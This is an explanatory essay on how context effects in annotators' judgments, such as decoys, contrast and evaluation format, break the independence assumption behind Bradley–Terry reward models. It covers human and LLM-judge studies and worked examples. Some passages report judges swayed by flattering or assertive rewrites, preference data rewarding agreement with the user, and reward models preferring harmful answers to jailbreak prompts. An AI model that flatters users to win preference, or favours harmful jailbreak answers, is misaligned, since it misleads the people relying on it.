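# Context effects in annotators' judgments: error or preference for reward modeling?

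## What is a context effect, and how does it reach a reward model?

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgments. Annotators, who are people or sometimes models standing in for people, read several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those marks and scores each response, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly. Annotators' judgments depend partly on which other responses they see. A context effect is a change in how someone judges two options relative to each other, caused by the other options or by how the question is asked, while the two options stay the same.

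Suppose an annotator reads two answers to the question of why bread rises. Answer A is accurate but long, and deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for brevity. Answer B is short but skips a step, and deserves 6 for accuracy and 8 for brevity. She prefers A to B. A week later, she sees the same two answers with a third, C, which deserves 5 for accuracy and 7 for brevity. C is a slightly longer and slightly worse version of B, and she has no interest in it, but this time she prefers B to A. Both judgments go into the training data, and a reward model that gives each answer one score has to fit them.

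### From a judgment to a trained model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the usual pipeline for text. A language model writes several responses to each prompt (four, in their case), and annotators pick the best one. The team asked for picks because people had struggled, in early trials, to give consistent fine-grained marks, and it offered four options because an annotator then has to read the prompt only once. Next the team fits the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, so that the responses people picked get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. The last stage trains the policy, the model that will actually answer users. It starts as a copy of the original language model, writes a response, receives the reward model's number for it and shifts towards whatever earns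 more. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rounds of this. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, so the quantity that training pushes up is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy, ρ the original model and β the strength of the penalty.

OpenAI used the same pipeline for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. OpenAI then split each ranking into all of its pairs, which gives 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. An annotator may have placed A above B while ranking seven other responses, but the training formula leaves out those seven and contains only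 A, B and the fact that A ranked higher. This context is also missing when the policy trains, because the reward model then scores each new response by itself.

### The formula and what it assumes

To get from pairs to scores, most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common objective for reward models. It gives the chance that an annotator prefers A to B as

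$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

For a choice from a larger set *S*, the formula keeps its shape and the denominator grows:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}$$

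Ziegler and colleagues fitted this version to their four-way choices. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to whole rankings by applying the formula to the choice of the top response, removing that response and applying the formula again to the rest. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It derives the method under both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, so the method still relies on the assumption.

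The assumption shows up if one divides the probability of A by the probability of B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{e^{r(A)} / \sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(B)} / \sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}} = e^{r(A) - r(B)}$$

The sum cancels, so the odds of A against B must stay the same whatever other responses the annotator can see. Economists and statisticians call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. When *S* holds only A and B, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the same odds.

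A numerical example shows the conflict with the bread example. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A when they see only A and B, but when C is added, 40 choose A, 55 choose B and 5 choose C. The odds of A against B fall from 1.5 to about 0.73. No pair of fixed scores can produce both odds, because the first requires A to have the higher score and the second requires B to have it.

Data made up only of pairs can violate the formula too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. In a cycle, the context for judging each option is the option it is compared with.

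### The effects themselves

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, first reported the pattern in the bread example, now called the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it, a decoy, joins the set. The decoy must be worse than one option on every count but better than the other on at least one, which is why C has to beat A on brevity. The effect violates both IIA and regularity, the weaker rule that a new option never raises an existing option's share. In the formula above, a new response only adds to the denominator, so every existing share has to fall, but B's share rose from 40% to 55%.

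The table applies this effect and four others to the same two answers. The marks, for accuracy and then brevity, are invented.

| Effect | What changes around A (9, 4) and B (6, 8) | Textbook shift |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | C (5, 7) appears, worse than B on both counts | Towards B |
| Compromise | D (10, 1) appears, extremely accurate and extremely long | Towards A, now the middle option |
| Similarity | A reworded copy of A (9, 4) appears | Away from A, whose supporters split |
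| Contrast with recent items | The annotator has just read several answers with a brevity of about 2 | Towards A, which no longer seems long |
| Joint or separate evaluation | The annotator judges A and B one at a time instead of side by side | Towards B, if brevity is easier to judge alone than accuracy |

Remembered responses count as part of the comparison set, along with those on the screen, because they can also create contrast. The last row depends on which attributes people can judge without a comparison. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but people may not notice a missing step in an explanation until they see a fuller answer next to it. AI training uses both formats. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one response in isolation, from rankings, which compare responses.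 He says that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps the ratings separately.

The similarity effect is a separate case because it can arise without anyone changing their mind. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that guesses a person's favorite pet, in a population where half love dogs and half love cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. If "feline" is added, the cat lovers split between two words for the same animal and the dog lovers still choose "dog", so the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1 to 2. With three equal scores, the formula instead predicts a third for each. Almost any piece of text has near-equivalents like these, and the paper concludes that human preferences for text violate IIA in general. It also shows that the fitted scores can end up favoring the less popular answer. A violation of IIA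 in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that any single annotator's judgment changed. Showing such a change requires comparing the same person's choices, or those of comparable groups, with and without the extra response.

The directions in the table can also reverse. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose among small counting jobs that differed in the number of screens and the number of objects on each screen. In some rounds the workers then had to do the job they had picked, so they could learn what they liked. Context effects appeared even after this experience, which counts against the idea that they affect only people who have not yet made up their minds. But adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it was meant to help. After a further experiment with consumer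 goods and gambles, Liu and Trueblood called the reversal quite robust. Anyone correcting for an attraction effect in AI feedback would first have to measure both its direction and its size there.

### Why more data does not help

Annotators often disagree even when nothing about the comparison changes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used four-way choices, and on two of their tasks the researchers themselves agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of this disagreement is real difference in taste, and some is noise from slips, tiredness, or arbitrary choices between two answers that are about equally good.

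Noise pushes labels in both directions, so it averages out as labels accumulate. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some idea of how much noise training can tolerate. The researchers drew 300,000 comparison labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend they had found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and they guess that noisy labels simply require more samples. However, the simulated noise was, by design, independent of what else was in the comparison set.

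A context effect shifts judgments in the same direction each time the same context appears, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. If every annotator sees C, A's share of the choices between A and B will be near 42% after a thousand labels and even closer to 42% after a million, rather than the 60% it would have been without C. Agreement rates are no help in detecting the effect either, because two annotators who both see C may both switch to B and therefore agree.

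Not every systematic bias is a context effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that preference models favor longer responses, that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and that people prefer responses that agree with them. These may well be faults in the data. But if a preference for length adds the same amount to a response's value in every comparison, a single score can represent it, and IIA still holds. With a context effect, the same response needs different scores depending on which other responses it is compared with.

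### Error or preference

On the error view, context effects distort preferences, and designers should keep them out of the reward. The best argument for this view is that C doesn't change the answer the user receives. If someone asks why bread rises, whether answer A or B helps depends on its accuracy and length, and adding C changes neither. An annotator whose judgment flips when C appears must be responding to something the user will never see, and a policy trained on such flips learns partly about the layout of the annotation task. Lambert warns that systematic biases in preference data pass straight into the model, and that hard optimization then amplifies them.

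On the preference view, at least some context effects are part of what people want, and no context-free judgment exists for a designer to recover by cleaning the data. An answer is long only relative to other answers, and a gap in an explanation is often visible only beside a fuller one, so the annotator may have learned something true about the answer from the comparison. Users also compare answers when they ask for a second draft, try another assistant, or remember yesterday's reply. Showing A and B alone is also a context, and a designer who treats it as neutral needs to justify that choice. Someone can hold this view and still reject some effects, such as the influence of a decoy like C.

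A designer may remove the effect, average over it without knowing, or model it. A designer who removes it wants a context-free score, one that depends only on the prompt and the response. To get one, the designer can avoid the effect when collecting judgments, for instance by never showing a decoy, or estimate the shift and subtract it afterwards.

If a team doesn't decide how to handle context effects, it averages over them by default, pooling labels from every comparison set and fitting one score per response. If half of the comparisons between A and B come from bare pairs and half from sets with C, the pooled share for A is about 51%, and A narrowly wins. If three quarters come from sets with C, the share is about 47% and B wins. The winner then depends on a sampling schedule that someone chose for other reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally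 that when preferences differ across contexts or groups, Bradley–Terry reward learning can behave like a hidden rule for weighing those preferences against each other.

Modeling the effect requires a context-conditioned reward, which takes the comparison set or the situation of use as an extra input. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) score each item by adding a correction for every other item present to its base value. In their worked example, item *a* has a base value of 0.1 and item *b* has 0.2. When the third item is *c*, the corrections bring *a* to 1.1 and *b* to 0.8, so *a* ranks higher. When the third item is *d*, the scores are 0.7 and 0.9, and the order flips, much as the annotator's did over the bread. A reward model built this way could fit both of her judgments. But there is no annotator's screen during policy training to supply the comparison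 set, so someone has to choose one.

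## How strongly do judgments of AI responses depend on the comparison?

Researchers have tested two of the five effects directly on people who judge AI systems: the difference between joint and separate evaluation, and contrast with recent items. The evidence for attraction, compromise and similarity comes from people choosing between options such as consumer goods or job candidates, and from language models that stand in for annotators. The evidence from models needs to be considered separately, because a model may have a bias that people lack, or lack one that people have.

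### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the two answers side by side and either picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then turned the scores into rankings, so that a 5 beat a 4, and counted how often these rankings matched the side-by-side judgments. They ran the same comparison on a much larger set with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator.

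| Verdicts from separate scores and from side-by-side choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one protocol, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two protocols therefore disagreed on 59.4% of the human comparisons. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the detailed results swap these figures.) Most of that disagreement involves a tie. A seven-point scale is too coarse to show small differences, so a person who gives both answers a 5 hasn't contradicted someone else who slightly prefers the first. The protocols produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, which is about a third of the cases where both produced a winner. Two unrelated protocols would have differed in half of those cases.

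Even these reversals mix the effect of the protocol with ordinary disagreement, because different people did the scoring and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues' agreement check gives a rough idea of how much ordinary disagreement there is. On the side-by-side task, they compared the fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between the scores and choices in the table is 63.1%. Changing the protocol thus lowered agreement about as much as going from a panel of three to a single person within one protocol. Two panels should agree more closely than a panel and one person, so some effect of the protocol may well remain, but it is much smaller than one might infer from the 59.4% figure.

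Another test in the same paper isolates the effect of the comparison better. Annotators saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7, so the scale stayed the same and only the visible alternative changed. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons, so the disagreement doesn't come only from asking for a choice instead of a number. It's still unclear how much comes from the comparison, because Bansal and colleagues don't report the same figure for two independent rounds of separate scoring.

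Annotators' explanations suggest that at least some of the shift is real. In one case, people comparing answers side by side preferred a dense answer and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density. Bansal and colleagues also mention a reverse case, in which the denser answer scored higher separately but people comparing side by side preferred the other for its accuracy. Length made no difference under either protocol, as preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. The pairs on which the protocols gave different results were also closer in quality, and annotators disagreed with each other about them more often. This is consistent with a context effect, which would matter most when two answers are close in quality, but it is equally consistent with noise.

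The protocol also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on 46,500 of its side-by-side choices. They used each for best-of-*n* selection, in which Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to an instruction and they kept the one with the highest reward. On 553 new instructions, people then judged the results against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers side by side, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people scored answers separately, the gains over Alpaca-7B without selection were 5.0 points with the model trained on scores and 4.3 with the one trained on choices.

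Bansal and colleagues conclude that each protocol favors the policy trained on it. Their evidence is stronger for side-by-side comparison, where the choice-trained policy led by 5.9 points. Under separate scoring, the score-trained policy led by only 0.7 points, and with 553 instructions a single win rate already has a standard error of about two points. A safer conclusion is that the advantage of training on choices disappeared when people judged answers one at a time. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator and when the researchers converted the scores into rankings before training.

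### What the annotator saw before

Annotators who rate many items in a row remember some of the earlier ones. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested whether earlier items affect later ratings, using videos of programs playing Atari games. They recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers for six randomized experiments. Each worker watched and rated one program, then another, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). In the main experiments, the second program was of middling skill. The first was a beginner for one group, an expert for another, and another middling player for the control group.

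People who had just watched a beginner rated the middling program higher than the control group did, and people who had watched an expert rated it lower. Both shifts appeared in all three games, with p-values below 0.01. The groups were small, with 31 to 41 people in each after the team dropped workers who failed questions about the task. Still, the effect was not small. If the reported results are read as Mann–Whitney statistics, they imply that a random member of the beginner group rated the program above a random member of the control group about two times in three, counting ties as half, compared with one time in two if there were no effect. The expert group differed from the control group by almost the same amount in the other direction.

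The control ratings came from the first video people watched and the other ratings from the second, so the viewing order also differed. This difference cannot explain shifts in opposite directions, though it could make one of them look larger than it is. In a further experiment, the researchers displayed the game score to give people an objective standard. Ratings still rose after people watched a beginner, but the drop after an expert was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The effect also weakened when the second program was quite skilled, having completed 80% of its training. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that people could hardly see a difference between that program and the expert.

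For text, the result applies most directly to ratings of single responses. If an annotator has just read something excellent and marks the next two responses down equally, her choice between those two stays the same. Random ordering also helps, because it spreads the contrast over all the responses. The risk is greater when quality changes over time. If a policy improves every week, annotators may score the same response lower in the tenth week than in the first.

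The abstract also reports that contrast effects reduced performance by up to 98%, but that figure comes from simulations without human feedback. An artificial trainer multiplied the game's true reward by a factor that shrank as the program's best score rose. When the factor shrank exponentially at every new high score, the average score in Breakout fell from 24.2 to 0.3. But when it shrank linearly and only once, halfway through training, the program did better than with the true reward in all four games tested, and scored about twice as much in Beam Rider. Ramesh and colleagues designed these schedules to imitate contrast effects and did not fit them to the ratings in their experiments. The 98% is therefore an estimate of what a severe and constantly changing bias could do, and it provides little evidence about the shifts they measured in people.

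Strain or tiredness might change judgments too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer responses that reassure the user immediately and without conditions. This is related to the context effect but distinct from it, because the cause is the annotator's condition, although distressing material earlier in the queue could cause that condition. In their illustration, 20% of labels come from annotators in a changed state, which raises the chance of preferring a certain response by 15 percentage points. The pooled preference then rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%.

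Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured none of this. The numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labelers, with little from people who rank responses. They offer a formal argument, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model. The pilot would check whether their measures of reassuring language are reliable, but they acknowledge it could not show whether annotators' stress caused any difference. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records of individual annotators that outsiders do not have.

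Other researchers have examined how stable annotators' judgments are more generally. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) find systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a test of whether annotators notice when someone secretly swaps their choice.

### Decoys and human annotators

The bread example depends on a decoy. A limited search of arXiv found no experiment that adds a decoy response to a human annotation task, though one may exist elsewhere. Xu and colleagues base their argument on near-synonyms and report no experiment on annotators.

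Results from other kinds of choice are an uncertain guide to judgments of AI responses, because researchers dispute how robust the attraction effect is (summarized in Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*). Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) and Yang and Lynn (2014) reported that they failed to replicate the effect, while Huber, Payne and Puto (2014) maintained that it appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

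Both sides could be right. If so, how much the effect matters for AI feedback depends on how closely annotation resembles the original design. In that design, the options differ on just two clear attributes, so the decoy is easy to recognize. AI responses differ in many ways at once, and an annotator may not notice that one is a worse version of another, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect. But Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 hiring study by Slaughter and colleagues that found the effect when people assessed candidates on video, without any numbers. They also cite work in which a badly placed decoy had no effect or the opposite effect, which fits the reversal that Liu and Trueblood found.

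Decoys probably occur in annotation by accident, because when a model generates several responses to the same prompt, some are likely to be slightly worse versions of others. The studies here did not measure how often this happens or whether it changes what annotators choose.

### Language models as judges: pairs or single scores

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, which makes these experiments much cheaper, but the models' judgments can differ from people's. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both answers the same score in 57.4% of Bansal and colleagues' pairs, while people did so in 40.8%. It also chose ties more often than people did when comparing answers side by side. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores disagreed with its own side-by-side choices 50% of the time.

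In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone sways AI judges more when they compare two responses directly or score each one alone. The judges were four open models, two small and two large, from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers first recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a common set of test conversations. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judges' preference flipped to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly and about 9% when they scored each alone.

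This isn't strictly a context effect, because the rewriting changes one of the options, but it does suggest that tone counts for more when a judge compares two responses than when it scores them separately. Single scores may be stable partly because they seldom separate responses, and a method that seldom separates responses will also seldom reverse their order. In another test, both responses obeyed every formatting instruction, which was the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. The judges correctly gave equal scores to between 85% and 93% of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Yet single scoring also held up when the responses did differ in quality. When one response broke an instruction and an assertive tone disguised the fault, single scoring still identified the better response about as often as before, while direct comparison became much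 less accurate.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better format depends on the responses. They tested judges on 1,131 ordinary MT-Bench judgments and on 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one response looks good but fails to do what the user asked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared |
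|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Comparing responses helped every model judge ordinary pairs but made its judgments worse on misleading ones. According to Jeong and colleagues, a second response supplies useful information when both are honest attempts, but also draws attention to superficial differences. In 64 of the 100 wrong comparisons they read, the judge accurately described the flaw in the worse response but still chose that response. One task asked for a witty headline summarizing an article about a study of spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that the punning headline might be sensationalized but still preferred it.

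The table is limited evidence about the value of comparison for two reasons. First, the MT-Bench labels record which of two responses people preferred, so the format favors a judge that also compares, as it favored the choice-trained policy in Bansal and colleagues' evaluation. Second, the harm on misleading pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. All of these models are old, and the harm may be smaller still for current ones.

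Jeong and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the judge first writes an assessment of each response alone and then compares the responses with both assessments in view. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs from 36% to 54% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs at about 61%. When the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both responses in view, its accuracy on misleading pairs reached only 38%, so most of the gain came from assessing each response without seeing the other.

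### Language models as judges: adding or changing an option

An appendix to Tripathi and colleagues' paper contains the closest thing to a direct test of IIA on AI responses. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses, A, B and C, then replaced C with a fourth response, D. When C or D was listed last, the order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it was listed first, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the order reverses when the same model ranks the same three responses twice, so some of these reversals may be random variation.

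Neither C nor D was chosen to be a worse version of A or B. Valkanova and Yordanov did use deliberate decoys, but with job candidates instead of responses. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one case, a nursing candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and a rival had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which is worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the rival on patient care. The researchers averaged over all six orders of the candidates to cancel the models' bias towards particular positions in the list.

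Adding the decoy made the first candidate more likely to get the job in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. In the exception, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the first candidate. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had earlier adapted Huber and colleagues' design to choices between products and, according to Valkanova and Yordanov, also found an attraction effect.

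The most careful measurement comes from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer queries, and the options were labels for what the customer wanted. They measured how adding a third label changed the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one. Because Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, they ran every set of options twice and subtracted the random variation. This makes the result easier to interpret than Tripathi and colleagues' reversal rates.

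Every kind of added label changed the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in either direction. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received almost no probability itself, had an effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%, which is the similarity effect. The data ruled out the attraction effect, which would have moved the odds towards the wrong answer.

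Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer tests the "cat" and "feline" problem. The IIA formula predicts that this will cut the correct label's probability from about 66% to 49%, because the wrong answer now counts twice. The probability fell only to 64%. Jev mostly divided the wrong answer's share between its two wordings.

Rajput and colleagues' rejection of attraction applies to a narrow case, because they chose most of their added labels for being similar in meaning to one of the originals, and a similar label is not necessarily a clearly worse one. Attraction did appear in the hiring experiments, where the decoy's numbers were obviously worse. These results are compatible, but we can't predict from either how a judge would treat a full response that is slightly worse than another. The position of the extra option mattered in the same way as in Tripathi and colleagues' test, with larger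 shifts when a similar label or a paraphrase came first. An ordinary language model that read the whole list in its prompt was less stable than Jev, and adding one label typically changed the ordinary model's odds by a factor of two to three.

Rajput and colleagues then removed the comparison by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The scores then barely depended on the other labels in the list, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when Jev chose from the list.

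## What does a reward model with one score per response learn from such judgments?

Context effects still influence a context-free score, because the reward model is trained on labels that contain them. As in the bread example, pooling labels from different comparison sets averages over these effects, and the fitting procedure determines what that average is.

### One score for pairs and triples

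Take two new answers, A and B, which annotators choose equally often when they see only those two. Now add D, a decoy slightly worse than A on every count. Suppose 60% of annotators then choose A, 38% choose B and 2% choose D.

A team that collected only pairs would fit equal scores for A and B. A team that collected only triples could reproduce all three shares exactly, with A ahead of B by ln(0.60/0.38), or about 0.46. If the data contain both, no fixed scores reproduce them, and training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each time an annotator chooses *y* from a set *S*, the log-likelihood gains the term

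$$r(y) - \ln \sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}$$

A small increase in A's score changes the total in proportion to the number of times annotators chose A minus the number of times the formula predicts they would. At the best fit, these two numbers are equal for every response.

With 100 pairs and 100 triples, annotators chose A 50 + 60 = 110 times and B 50 + 38 = 88 times. Writing *a*, *b* and *d* for the exponentials of the three scores, the fit must satisfy

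$$100\,\frac{a}{a+b} + 100\,\frac{a}{a+b+d} = 110, \qquad 100\,\frac{b}{a+b} + 100\,\frac{b}{a+b+d} = 88$$

The two left-hand sides differ only in having *a* or *b* as the numerator, so dividing one equation by the other gives *a*/*b* = 110/88 = 1.25. The fitted gap is ln(1.25), or about 0.22. The same calculation works for other mixtures.

| Training data | Fitted lead of A over B | Predicted share for A in a bare pair |
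|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 0 | 50% |
| Nine pairs for every triple | 0.04 | 51% |
| Equal numbers | 0.22 | 56% |
| Nine triples for every pair | 0.41 | 60% |
| Triples only | 0.46 | 61% |

With equal numbers of pairs and triples, the model is wrong about both. It predicts that A wins 56% of pairs, when the true figure is 50%, and 54% of triples, when the true figure is 60%.

The average would do no harm here if decoys helped A and B equally often. If half of the triples contained a worse version of B instead, with the shares reversed, the gap would be zero again. But a team that samples responses from a model has no guarantee of this balance, because the model may write many variations on one answer and few on another.

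### What the average weighs

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". Their examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion she applies, and irrational quirks in her judgment. An unrecorded decoy also fits the definition.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what training does with pairwise labels that no fixed scores can reproduce. In simplified notation, it minimizes

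$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{A,B\}} n_{AB}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{AB} \,\|\, \sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

where *n* is how often the data compare A with B, *p* is the share of those labels that favor A, and *D* measures how far the predicted share is from the observed one. If some set of scores matches every share, training finds it. Otherwise the frequent pairs dominate, and the largest errors tend to fall on the rare ones. Context effects thus enter at two points. The share *p* already pools every context in which annotators compared A with B, and the scores are then a compromise between the shares for different pairs.

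Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of pooling judgments with human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Changing the criterion is a bigger intervention than adding a decoy, because the two groups of annotators were answering different questions. In both cases, though, the reward model's training data doesn't include the difference, so the model can only average the judgments.

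Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to every response's value, then under mild conditions the fitted scores still rank responses by their average value. A decoy violates this assumption about the noise because it helps one particular response.

They also propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. A team can therefore treat a low figure as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, though they can't tell from it whether the cause is a decoy, a second criterion or a difference in taste.

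### Stable preferences and a reversed majority

In the decoy example, some annotators must have changed their judgment, because adding D could not have raised A's share if every annotator had a fixed ranking. Xu and colleagues show that a reward model can go wrong even when no annotator's judgment changes.

In a hypothetical population, 60% of people want one kind of message, 40% want another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the kind they like. Annotators choose among three messages, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The formula fits these shares by scoring the minority's message higher than each of the others by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If annotators had seen one message of each kind, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's message would have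 scored higher by about 0.41.

A policy trained on the three-way choices therefore shifts towards the kind of response that 40% of people want. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it ends up writing only that kind as the dataset grows. This result depends partly on their setup, in which the penalty for moving away from the original model loses its effect as data accumulate. With a fixed penalty of strength β, a score lead of 0.29 multiplies the odds of that kind of response by (4/3)^(1/β), which is about 1.3 when β is 1 and about 18 when β is 0.1.

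The theorem covers sets of *n* responses, with *n* at least 3, that the original model writes independently. Let *p* be the share of people who want the first kind of message and *q* the chance that the model writes that kind. The policy abandons the first kind if

$$p < F(q) = \frac{q - q^n}{1 - q^n - (1-q)^n}$$

*F* is the average share of first-kind messages in the sets that contain both kinds. (The other sets provide no evidence of which kind people prefer.) The first kind therefore loses when *F* is greater than the share of people who prefer it. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of people wanted the first kind and the model wrote it 80% of the time. With four responses per set, *F* is 0.66, so the first kind loses. As *q* approaches 1, *F* approaches 0.75, and a kind of message that nearly three quarters of people want can lose. The risk is greatest when the original model already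 writes mostly what people want.

Xu and colleagues then tested this with real text and a trained reward model. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers, and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers in the second. The annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

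On new pairs, the reward model trained on two answers per query predicted the annotators' choice about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a model that always chose GPT-4's answer would. The model trained on four answers per query did so less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. As before, three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

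This experiment used deliberately imbalanced data, one prompt and simulated annotators, although Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. It shows that the failure can persist in a working reward model, but not how often ordinary data contain such an imbalance.

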